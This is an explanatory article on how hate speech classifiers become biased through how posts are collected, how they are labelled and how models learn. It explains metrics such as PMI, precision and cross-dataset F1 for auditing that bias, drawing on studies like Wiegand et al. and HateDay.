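# Sources of Bias in Hate Speech Classifiers and How to Audit Them

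## What does a hate speech classifier do, and when is it biased?

A hate speech classifier is a program that reads a post and estimates whether it is hate speech, meaning language that attacks people for belonging to a group such as a race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Researchers have applied machine learning to this task since the early 2010s, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021). Platforms want classifiers because human moderation is expensive and hard to scale, and it exposes moderators, many of them badly paid contractors, to distressing material. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have all offered classifiers that other websites can use, as has Google's sister company Jigsaw with Perspective API. Software now makes some or all of the moderation decisions on most major platforms, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati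 and colleagues, 2025).

Hate speech classifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes can affect some groups more than others. A classifier may flag harmless posts about one group and miss attacks on another. Following a single post from the website to the classifier's decision shows where these uneven errors could arise.

### From post to verdict

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) report in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* that their classifier failed to recognise a gay man's tweet as harmless. The tweet, which was in their dataset, expressed his delight that an openly queer actor had the lead role in a film.

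Davidson and colleagues took a list of terms from Hatebase, a website that collects words its users regard as hate speech, and searched Twitter for people who had posted them. They downloaded 85.4 million tweets by 33,458 such people and randomly selected about 25,000 that contained a listed term. The film tweet was presumably included because it contained "gay" and "queer".

Next, paid workers on a crowdsourcing site used a written definition of hate speech to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three people read each tweet, and the majority decided. They labeled the film tweet "neither", which was right.

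The researchers then turned each tweet into a list of features, such as its words and short word sequences, and trained a statistical model to predict the workers' labels from those features. The model estimated a probability for each of the three classes and assigned the tweet to the most probable one. Classifiers with only two classes usually produce a single score instead, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a post counts as hateful. Davidson and colleagues attributed the error on the film tweet to its potentially offensive words, which the man had used in a positive sense.

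Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, write this sequence as a chain of functions. A sampler S takes a set of keywords K, which may be empty, and returns posts X. Annotation A takes those posts and a set of guidelines G and returns labels Y. A model M learns from both and produces predicted labels Y′:

S: K → X  
A: (X, G) → Y  
M: (X, Y) → Y′

Another function, F, turns the text into numbers before M can use it. What M can learn about hate speech from the labelled data is limited to the posts that S picked and the judgements that A produced under G.

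Garg and colleagues propose a taxonomy of bias that follows the chain. Sampling bias enters at S and annotation bias at A. Lexical bias is a learned link between certain words and the toxic label, whatever the context, and they treat it mainly as a consequence of the other two. They also group biases by whom they harm, using the categories of race, gender and "psychographic" traits such as political affiliation.

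Davidson's model is small by present standards. After 2018, the usual approach was to take BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled posts. Large language models are now used as well. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trains them to follow instructions for many kinds of harmful content. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three models a definition and asked whether a post was hate speech, without training the models themselves. The guidelines G then go straight into the prompt. S and A still matter because somebody has to collect and label the test posts, and at least one of the three models had already learned from other hate speech and toxicity datasets.

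### Hate speech and its relatives

The guidelines may use any of several overlapping terms. Abusive language is a broader category than hate speech and also includes insults, threats and harassment. Offensive language is usually broader still, covering rude or profane language even when it isn't aimed at anyone. Yin and Zubiaga distinguish the two by intention, which is a strong component of abuse but isn't necessary for offence. Jigsaw's researchers prefer the word "toxic" for a comment so rude or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 219 computer science papers and concluded that publications often use the wrong term for the language they study.

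Hate speech differs from other offensive language in the reason for the attack. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) treats the link between the hostility and the target's group membership as the defining feature. Melis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by breaking down 20 definitions from sources including research papers, platform rules and official documents. They define offensive language by three elements (a communication, a target and malevolent content). Hate speech has a fourth, which is that the attack concerns characteristics ascribed to the target's group. For example, calling a colleague an idiot is an insult, but saying that he is an idiot because he is Muslim is hate speech.

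Hate speech datasets don't share a common set of definitions. Of the 135 datasets that Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate*, 23 included no definition, 71 used an earlier one and 41 had their own. Researchers still have reason to combine datasets, because abusive tweets are rare. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) estimated that they make up between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the label. Two tweets illustrate the problems with combining datasets that use different definitions.

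The first tweet, written all in capitals, expresses relief from someone who has just got free of the worst experience of their "f*cking life". *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counts any profanity as offensive, so the tweet is a positive example in its dataset. In a hate speech dataset, it should be a negative example because it attacks nobody. A model trained on both datasets would get contradictory labels for the same kind of post.

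The second tweet approvingly quotes a Kendrick Lamar line containing the words "b*tch" and "h*e". In Davidson's data it is labeled offensive, not hate speech. But the first of the 11 criteria in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) is the use of a sexist or racial slur, and on a plain reading that makes the tweet hate speech. Here the labels differ even though the two datasets use the same name for the category.

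Renaming the labels does not help much, since somebody must decide where the middle category goes. Founta's data have four labels: hateful, abusive, spam and normal. *HateCheck* (2020), which presents a set of short written test cases, needs only two, so it counts everything except "hateful" as "non-hateful", including 27,150 abusive tweets. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) instead combines "hate speech" and "offensive" in Davidson's tweets into one class of toxicity. About 83% of the tweets are then positive, compared with about 5% if only hate speech counts.

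Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most public datasets are incompatible because they define equivalent concepts differently, and they want clearer shared categories. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single definition could cover hate speech and would prefer that dataset makers document their assumptions and value judgements. Either approach would at least warn users against combining datasets carelessly. This matters if Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) are right in *Subjective Isms?* that conflating hate and offence can invalidate findings about hate speech.

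### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B, and 100 posts in each set are hateful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged (true positives) | 80 | 60 |
| Hateful but missed (false negatives) | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless and left alone (true negatives) | 810 | 882 |

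The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, which is 10% for group A (90 of 900) and 2% for group B. The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses, 20% for A and 40% for B. Recall, the share of hateful posts that it catches, is therefore 80% for A and 60% for B. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, about 47% for A (80 of 170) and 77% for B (60 of 78). Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, so a gap in precision alone is weak evidence of bias. Prevalence is the same for both groups in this table.

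The classifier is right on 92% of all 2,000 posts, but this overall figure doesn't show the differences. Overall figures can mislead in real evaluations too. Davidson's classifier had an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but for hate speech alone the figures were 0.44 and 0.61. The overall figures were high because 76% of the tweets were in the "offensive" class, where the classifier did better.

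Raising the threshold makes a classifier flag fewer posts, which lowers false positives and raises false negatives. Group A has more false positives and fewer false negatives than group B, the pattern to expect if the model gives higher scores to every post that mentions A. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, constructed an example of this with comments containing the words "tall", "average" and "short". Their imaginary model separated toxic from harmless comments well within each set, but it scored every comment containing "short" too high. Using a single threshold for all three sets would produce unequal errors.

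Changing the definition of hate speech in a language model's prompt also shifts the balance of errors, though less predictably. In tests by Melis and colleagues, a more detailed definition sometimes reduced false negatives and sometimes mainly reduced false positives, and the effect varied across models.

All these counts depend on a reference label, the label that the evaluator treats as correct. The workers who labelled Davidson's tweets tended to see racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as only offensive. A model that reproduced their labels would have no errors when scored against them, but many when scored by Waseem and Hovy's criteria.

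### Unintended bias and the people it harms

Dixon and colleagues write that every machine learning model is "designed to express a bias." A toxicity model, for example, is meant to give toxic comments higher scores than harmless ones. A classifier has unintended bias when its errors differ systematically between groups in a way its makers did not want, as when a toxicity model gives higher scores to comments that contain the word "gay."

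Whether the bias leads to unfair treatment depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues consider three cases of a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, while other commenters wait longer. If the site publishes the checked comments in one batch, perhaps nobody is disadvantaged.

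When sites remove posts, the two kinds of error hurt different people. False positives silence harmless speakers, which Hartmann and colleagues call over-moderation. They cite research on disabled users who began to censor themselves and withdrew from platforms after wrongful removals. False negatives leave the targets of hate speech unprotected (under-moderation), and those people may leave too. In the table, group A is harmed more by false positives and group B more by false negatives. Lowering the threshold for everybody would catch more of the attacks on B but cause even more false alarms about A.

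A classifier can also be biased with respect to who writes a post or whom the post mentions. The tendency to flag harmless posts in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, is a bias related to the writer. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) shows bias related to the person mentioned with an example that changes only the name. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a toxicity score of 0.90, while "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69. With a threshold of 0.8, only the sentence about Timberlake would be flagged.

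Garg and colleagues do not organize their headings by this distinction, and their discussion of racial bias deals largely with posts attributed to Black writers. The distinction matters to an auditor because anyone can search a dataset for the word "Muslim", but the author's religion or race is seldom recorded, and guessing it from dialect is error-prone and ethically awkward. People also write about themselves. The man who praised the queer actor, for example, was gay and mentioned gay people, so nobody could tell from that one tweet which kind of bias had caused the misclassification.

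### One gap, several possible causes

"Biased data" is a common explanation for such gaps, but Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, think it is too broad to be useful. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose program rates women as less suitable for jobs tries the same fix, but collecting more records of women doesn't help. The engineer's problem was a lack of data, whereas her colleague already had enough. The colleague's labels were ratings by people who marked women down, and the additional ratings had the same bias.

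The 10% false positive rate for group A could likewise have started at any stage. Perhaps the sampler searched for slurs, so the training posts that name the group are mostly attacks. If so, the remedy is to add harmless posts that mention the group, as Dixon and colleagues did with sentences from Wikipedia.

Alternatively, the sample may be fine but the annotators mislabelled it, for instance because they mistook slurs that group members use among themselves for attacks. Adding more posts would not help if the same people labelled them under the same guidelines. Fixing the problem requires better instructions, other annotators or relabelling, and Garg and colleagues warn that no change to the model alone can directly repair such labels. This cause is also easy to overlook, because if the same annotators labelled the test posts, many of the wrongly flagged posts will count as true positives.

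The third possibility is that the posts and labels were both sound, but the model learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't what makes a post hateful. The group's name is a likely one. Developers can then change the training, for example by penalizing the weight the model gives to such names, or adjust the threshold afterwards.

Bias can have several causes, and reducing it can take several methods. Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection*, criticise treating bias mitigation as a single step, and they point to an experiment on gender terms in which combining three methods brought the largest improvement. The film tweet was already labelled correctly, so relabelling it would have changed nothing. To find out whether the word search or the model's reliance on single words caused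 the error, Davidson and colleagues would have had to add friendly tweets containing "gay", retrain the same model, and check whether the error went away.

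## How does the way posts are collected bias a dataset?

By Founta and colleagues' estimate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones. That gives a classifier little to learn from, and dataset makers would have to pay annotators to read the rest. Most therefore use focused sampling, which means collecting posts by keyword, topic or author to find more abuse than a random draw would. The dataset then no longer resembles the platform it came from. A classifier trained on it can learn the peculiarities of the search along with the features of abuse, and its scores will still look good as long as the test posts come from the same search.

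### How researchers look for abuse

Keyword search is the most common way to collect posts, used for 73 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed. Twenty-six datasets collected what people posted to particular pages or accounts, such as a subreddit, and 25 collected what particular users wrote. These counts overlap because 47 datasets combined several methods. Keyword search is still used. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in 15 African languages, started from keyword lists and added crowdsourced keywords and tweets collected by hand.

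The keywords used to collect posts determine what kinds of abuse a dataset can contain. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) checked three datasets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. Only 220 of the 24,783 tweets in Davidson's dataset contained none of them. This is expected, because the slurs came from Hatebase, which also supplied Davidson's search terms. Only 22 of the 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech had no listed word, so a model trained on this dataset has few examples of hate without slurs or swear words to learn from. In Founta's data, nearly half of the hateful tweets had no listed word.

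Founta and colleagues used a milder method, boosted random sampling. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. Of the 80,000 tweets they sent to annotators, 87.5% were chosen at random from those that remained. The other 12.5% had been rated strongly negative by a sentiment program and contained at least one offensive word.

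In biased topic sampling, researchers choose subjects or search terms that tend to attract abuse and collect all their posts from those, with no random sample as a base. Waseem and Hovy used 17 search terms, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show.

The choice of language and country can also bias a dataset. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed datasets in eight languages and found a bias towards English that has been shrinking. Wang and colleagues found no such decline, perhaps because the two surveys searched differently.

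### Six datasets and one odd score

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets made with these two kinds of sampling. They merged all the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive" and trained the same simple classifier, FastText, on each dataset. They tested it by cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the posts, testing on the remaining tenth, and rotating until every post had been used for testing. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the two classes.

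| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Posts | Abusive (%) | Explicit (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | boosted random | 312,737 | 9.6 | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | boosted random | 59,357 | 14.1 | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Razavi | various | boosted random | 1,525 | 31.9 | 64.7 | 83.3 |
| Warner | various | biased topic | 3,438 | 14.3 | 51.3 | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | biased topic | 16,165 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 80.5 |
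| Kumar | Facebook | biased topic | 15,000 | 58.1 | 32.7 | 70.4 |

"Explicit" is the share of abusive posts that contain at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The rest are implicitly abusive, for example through sarcasm or a stereotype. Implicit abuse should be harder to detect for a classifier that learns mostly from words, and the scores do fall as the explicit share falls. The exception is the Waseem dataset, where the classifier scored 80.5 even though less than half of the abuse is explicit.

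This exception mattered because Waseem's dataset was by far the most used for the task. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), which analyzed the same dataset, had already warned that filtering can introduce biases which "may go undetected," and Wiegand and colleagues looked for them.

### Which words go with the abusive label?

They began by ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

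PMI(word, abusive) = log₂ [ P(word, abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and the abusive label is log₂ [ P(abusive | word) / P(abusive) ]. A score of zero means no association. In the Warner dataset, 14.3% of posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. If each mention counts as one post, the ratio is about 0.80 / 0.143 = 5.6, and the PMI is about 2.5. A word that occurs only once, in an abusive post, would score even higher (log₂ of 1 / 0.143, or 2.8), so an auditor should leave out very rare words before reading a list of words ranked by PMI.

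In Founta's data, the ten words most predictive of abuse were nearly all insults, swear words and slurs. In Waseem's, they included "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search had brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and a large number were sexist. The other datasets sampled by topic had similar problems. "Hollywood" was among the most predictive words in Warner's, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media, and common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were strongly associated with abuse in Kumar's.

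To test how this affects a classifier, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 randomly sampled tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were. Even if 25 tweets were abusive and the classifier flagged all of them, it also flagged 325 of the 475 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 68%.

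This second test is more convincing than the ranking alone because it measures errors on posts that the original search did not select. It also takes little work. But it only works for words that somebody already suspects, and the sample contains too few abusive posts to estimate false negatives well.

The ranking scores each word separately, so it can miss a phrase made up of harmless words. It also depends on how annotators labeled the posts. Two of the top five words in Founta's data are spellings of "n*gga", which many Black Americans use among themselves. Nobody can tell from the ranking whether the search found mostly hostile uses or the annotators misread friendly ones.

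*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) used a variant that needs no labels, calculating PMI between group names and traits in RedditBias, a benchmark for measuring bias in language models. Of 9,496 pairs, the strongest links were between "mother" and both "overprotective" and "overbearing", followed by pairs such as "jewish" and "shooter". The same calculation would work on a hate speech dataset before annotation.

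### Deleting the words and retraining

Wiegand and colleagues then tested how much the F1 score of 80.5 depended on the suspicious words. From the 100 words most associated with abuse, they picked 25 that they thought had nothing to do with it, such as "announcer" and "sport", deleted them from the dataset, and trained and tested again. F1 fell to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Each deletion removed only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

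The search terms helped predict the labels, which they should not have done if they served only to find relevant tweets. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones, so a classifier could get some labels right just by recognising the term that had retrieved the tweet.

The drop of nearly six points probably underestimates the bias, because the researchers deleted only 100 words, and a model without "football" may still use other words from the same conversations. In a dataset collected with slurs, however, the test could overestimate the bias, since deleting the search terms would also remove real evidence of hate. A useful control, which Wiegand and colleagues do not report, would be to delete equally frequent words at random and measure how far F1 falls.

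### One author, almost all the racism

Another weakness of the Waseem dataset is that three accounts wrote most of its racist and sexist tweets. One account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, about 99%, and the next most prolific wrote eight. Two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets. A classifier could therefore do well on the dataset by recognising three people's style and favourite subjects. Some researchers had improved their results on it by giving the model information about the author, but Wiegand and colleagues did not expect this improvement to carry over to real platforms, where abuse comes from far more people.

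An auditor can check whether a model relies on who wrote a post by counting posts per author in each class, then splitting the data so that no author appears in both the training and test sets. If the score is much lower than with an ordinary random split, the model was relying on who wrote the posts. For the racist tweets in Waseem's dataset, the count alone is enough, because one author wrote all but about 20 of them. Splitting by author would leave only about 20 racist tweets for either training or testing.

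One remedy is to cap the number of posts per author. Garg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 abusive tweets per user in the Waseem data and added abusive tweets from the Davidson data. Models trained on the combined data did substantially better on an unseen dataset. Garg and colleagues note that some of the gain may have come from topics that the new training data shared with the test data.

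Splitting by author requires each author's identity or a code that stands for it. When many people repeat the same slogan or hashtag, the same wording still appears on both sides of the split.

### Testing on somebody else's data

Biases of this kind are mostly specific to one dataset, so a model that relies on them should do badly on another. Wiegand and colleagues trained a model on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. In the table below, each row is a training set and each column is a test set. The diagonal repeats the cross-validation scores for each dataset.

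| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 88.2 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | 71.8 | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

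The Kaggle and Founta models were almost interchangeable, although one was trained on Wikipedia comments and the other on Twitter posts. The Waseem model scored only 53.0 to 61.7 on the other datasets, so its 80.5 on its own dataset was misleading. Dataset size does not explain these low scores. The Razavi dataset has less than a tenth as many posts as the Waseem dataset and a similar share of abuse, but the model trained on it scored 72.2 on the Wikipedia comments, 11 points more than the Waseem model.

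According to Yin and Zubiaga, F1 most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points when researchers test a model on a different dataset. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops for newer models. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a language model trained to classify text as safe or harmful), had an F1 of 85.3 on HateBenchSet, whose posts come from language models, but 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech, a set of human posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Another model, Cardiff-RoBERTa, fell from 90.8 on Davidson's data to 68.8 on Measuring Hate Speech. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) applies the same design to languages, training a classifier on each of 14 and testing it on all the others.

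Cross-dataset tests do not isolate the effect of sampling, because two datasets usually also differ in platform, date and definition. Waseem and Hovy labelled tweets as sexist or racist even if they were politely worded, so a model that has learned to spot rudeness will miss some of them however well its training posts were collected. Merging categories to make the labels match can create further differences. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which reduced sixteen datasets to "hate" and "neutral", cautions readers about this when comparing them. In Zhang's case, the continuous severity score in Measuring Hate Speech had to be split into two classes, and the choice of threshold may account for part of Llama Guard's drop.

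Zhang and colleagues suspect that imbalanced training data contributed, but they did not test this. They report that in HateXplain, a widely used set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten least frequent for 2.7%. Anyone can make such a count if the dataset records who was attacked, but Davidson's dataset does not.

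### Is it the search or the platform?

Wiegand's comparison of sampling methods has the same difficulty, since the six datasets also came from different places. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two. They took the Wikipedia comments and a second collection of 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. From each they drew random subsets of 20,000 and also topic-based subsets of 20,000, selected with words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They then trained and tested a classifier within each subset. The F1 scores for the abusive class were:

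| | Random subset | Topic subset |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling lowered the score by about 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. Changing the source lowered it by 32 points for the random subsets and 23 for the topic subsets. These results support Razo and Kübler's conclusion that the source can matter more than the sampling strategy. However, their estimate that the strategy has an effect of only about 1% is too low for the abusive class.

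"Source" here includes the labelling scheme as well as the commenters, however, because the two collections differed in both. The topic subsets were also milder than Waseem's dataset, because Razo and Kübler drew them from large existing collections using a long list of subjects. When they narrowed the topic to comments containing "Trump", the share of abuse rose from 9.3% to 13.6%, and F1 for the abusive class rose from 28.9 to 38.9. The choice of topic evidently matters as much as the decision to sample by topic.

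They also examined explicit abuse. Wiegand's lexicon contained many words that are not abusive, and three native speakers who checked its base version rejected words such as "aloof" and "gossip". With a vetted list of 151 words, about 65% of the abusive Wikipedia comments were explicit, whether sampled by topic or at random. On Civil Comments, the topic subsets had more explicit abuse than the random ones, about 39% compared with 32%. So the link between topic sampling and implicit abuse in Wiegand's six datasets may be due to where the posts came from.

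These results do not show that the Waseem dataset is sound, because Razo and Kübler measured how hard each subset was for a classifier trained on that same subset, and the problem with Waseem's data was that it was too easy. Still, an auditor should not assume that searching by topic makes a dataset badly biased, or that starting from a random sample makes it sound.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found a bias of the second kind in the harmless posts. They used about 160,000 of the Wikipedia comments, which come from the pages where editors discuss articles. A topic model, a program that groups words which tend to occur together, sorted the comments into 20 topics without using the labels. Eleven of the topics were about editing, with typical words like "page", "edit" and "article". These topics made up 54% of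 all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones, so the dataset's examples of normal conversation were largely about Wikipedia.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fine-tuned BERT on the comments and tested it on tweets from Founta's and Waseem's data. When they trained only on the editing topics, the model wrongly flagged many ordinary tweets, apparently because anything that wasn't about editing looked abnormal. When they removed those topics instead, F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89 and F1 on the tweets rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90, though the share of racist tweets the model caught fell from 35% to 32%. More than half of the labels had therefore contributed almost nothing. They recommend running a topic model before annotation and thinning out the topics that are peculiar to the platform, which would save most of the money spent on those labels.

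### Measuring the influence of keywords before annotation

Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, also start from a topic model. They propose two scores for how closely a dataset's topics resemble the keywords that researchers use to find hate speech. Suppose the model produces a set of topics T, each with n typical words w, and there are m keywords k. The similarity of two words, sim, is the cosine between their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Then:

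B1 = average over all topics of [ (1 / nm) × the sum of sim(w, k) over all pairs ]  
B2 = average over all topics of [ the largest sim(w, k) of any pair ]

For example, an invented topic might contain the words "football" and "commentator", and the keywords might be "woman" and "sexist". If the four similarities between topic words and keywords are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the topic contributes their mean, 0.25, to B1 and the largest, 0.4, to B2. B1 is high if the topics as a whole are close to the keywords, and B2 is high if most topics contain at least one word that is close or identical to a keyword.

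Ousidhoum and colleagues applied the scores to eleven datasets in seven languages. An Arabic dataset collected from the accounts of Syrian and Lebanese politicians was less tied to the keywords than the others, though they warn that such a dataset may reflect the style of those accounts instead. When they replaced their general keyword list with the terms used to build two of the datasets, the scores changed by at most 0.03. They took this as a sign that existing datasets are much alike despite their different search terms.

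It could also mean that the scores are not very sensitive to the keywords. The number of topics, which the auditor must choose, can make a bigger difference. For the French dataset, B1 was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. There is no set score at which a dataset counts as biased. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing successive rounds of one collection using the same settings.

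B1 and B2 ignore the labels, so an auditor can calculate them before paying any annotators, but this also limits what the auditor can detect. If half the posts with "Muslim" in a dataset are attacks and half are holiday greetings, a model could learn that the word itself is harmless. It could not learn this from a dataset in which all such posts are attacks, yet the two datasets could get the same scores.

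### Keeping a random sample next to the search

Better keywords might reduce this bias. Garg and colleagues report that van Rosendaal and colleagues tried to find such keywords automatically, using Reddit posts with about as many upvotes as downvotes. Tweets found with these keywords were only slightly more toxic than unfiltered tweets, and the researchers did not check whether the bias was lower.

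Another approach is to keep the keyword search but also label a random sample. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau et al., 2026) did this with YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. It covers all speech about gender, hostile or not, but the design would also suit hate speech. For each country, it sampled 1,500 comments by keyword (at most 20 per keyword in the initial draw), 1,500 uniformly at random, and 200 that contained none of the keywords. In the keyword sample, 66% of the comments were about gender, compared with 24% to 35% in the random samples.

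Koch and colleagues used the random sample to check whether the search had inflated their results, and found that it had not, at least for the basic task of recognising that a comment is about gender. The best classifier they trained themselves scored 0.83 on all the comments and 0.84 on the random ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on both.

Hate speech is a harder case because it is much rarer. At the rates Founta and colleagues estimated, 1,500 random tweets would contain between 2 and 45 abusive ones. That sample would be large enough to estimate how often a classifier flags harmless posts, but it would contain too few abusive posts to reliably estimate how often the classifier misses them. To estimate both, researchers need a far larger random sample, like the one taken from a day of Twitter for the HateDay dataset.

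Weighting lets a small sample include more abusive posts and still represent the whole collection. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) built one of its samples from 500 tweets that automatic tools had marked as abusive and negative, and 500 from the rest. It recorded how likely each tweet was to be chosen. If the marked tweets made up 5% of the whole collection but half of the sample, each would count as 0.1 of a tweet and each of the others as 1.9, so the weighted results would describe the whole collection. This works only if every post had some chance of selection. Davidson's dataset could not include hateful tweets without a word from the list, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

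## How do dataset scores compare with performance on ordinary posts?

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a dataset of 100,000 posts of which 30% are hateful, it flags 24,000 hateful posts and 1,400 harmless ones, so its precision is about 94%. On a platform where 0.7% of posts are hateful, it flags 560 hateful posts and 1,986 harmless ones in every 100,000, so its precision is about 22%. The classifier is equally good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in both places, but its precision is lower on the platform because hateful posts are rarer there.

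With recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence p, the formula is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

To reach 50% precision on the platform, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 2% to about 0.56% while still catching 80% of hate speech. The same improvement would raise precision on the dataset only from 94% to 98%, so a developer who tested only there might not pursue it.

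Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds. The evaluator ranks the posts by score and, at each hateful post, calculates the share of posts up to that point that are hateful. The mean of these shares is the average precision, which corresponds to the area under a curve of precision against recall. If three of ten posts are hateful and rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 72%. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence of hateful posts, which is 30% in the imaginary dataset and 0.7% on the platform.

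### A day of Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how public classifiers perform on ordinary posts. They started with about 375 million tweets, all those posted publicly in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

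On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, the "identity attack" score from Perspective API, and two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Across all models and places, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's short written test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

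Perspective did best on the random tweets in every language except German, where an open classifier was slightly ahead. Its average precision, in per cent, was:

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
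| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | – | 6.5 ± 3.8 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish version, and Perspective does not officially support Turkish. (The English score on academic datasets is 58.9 in the paper's main results but 52.9 in its appendix.)

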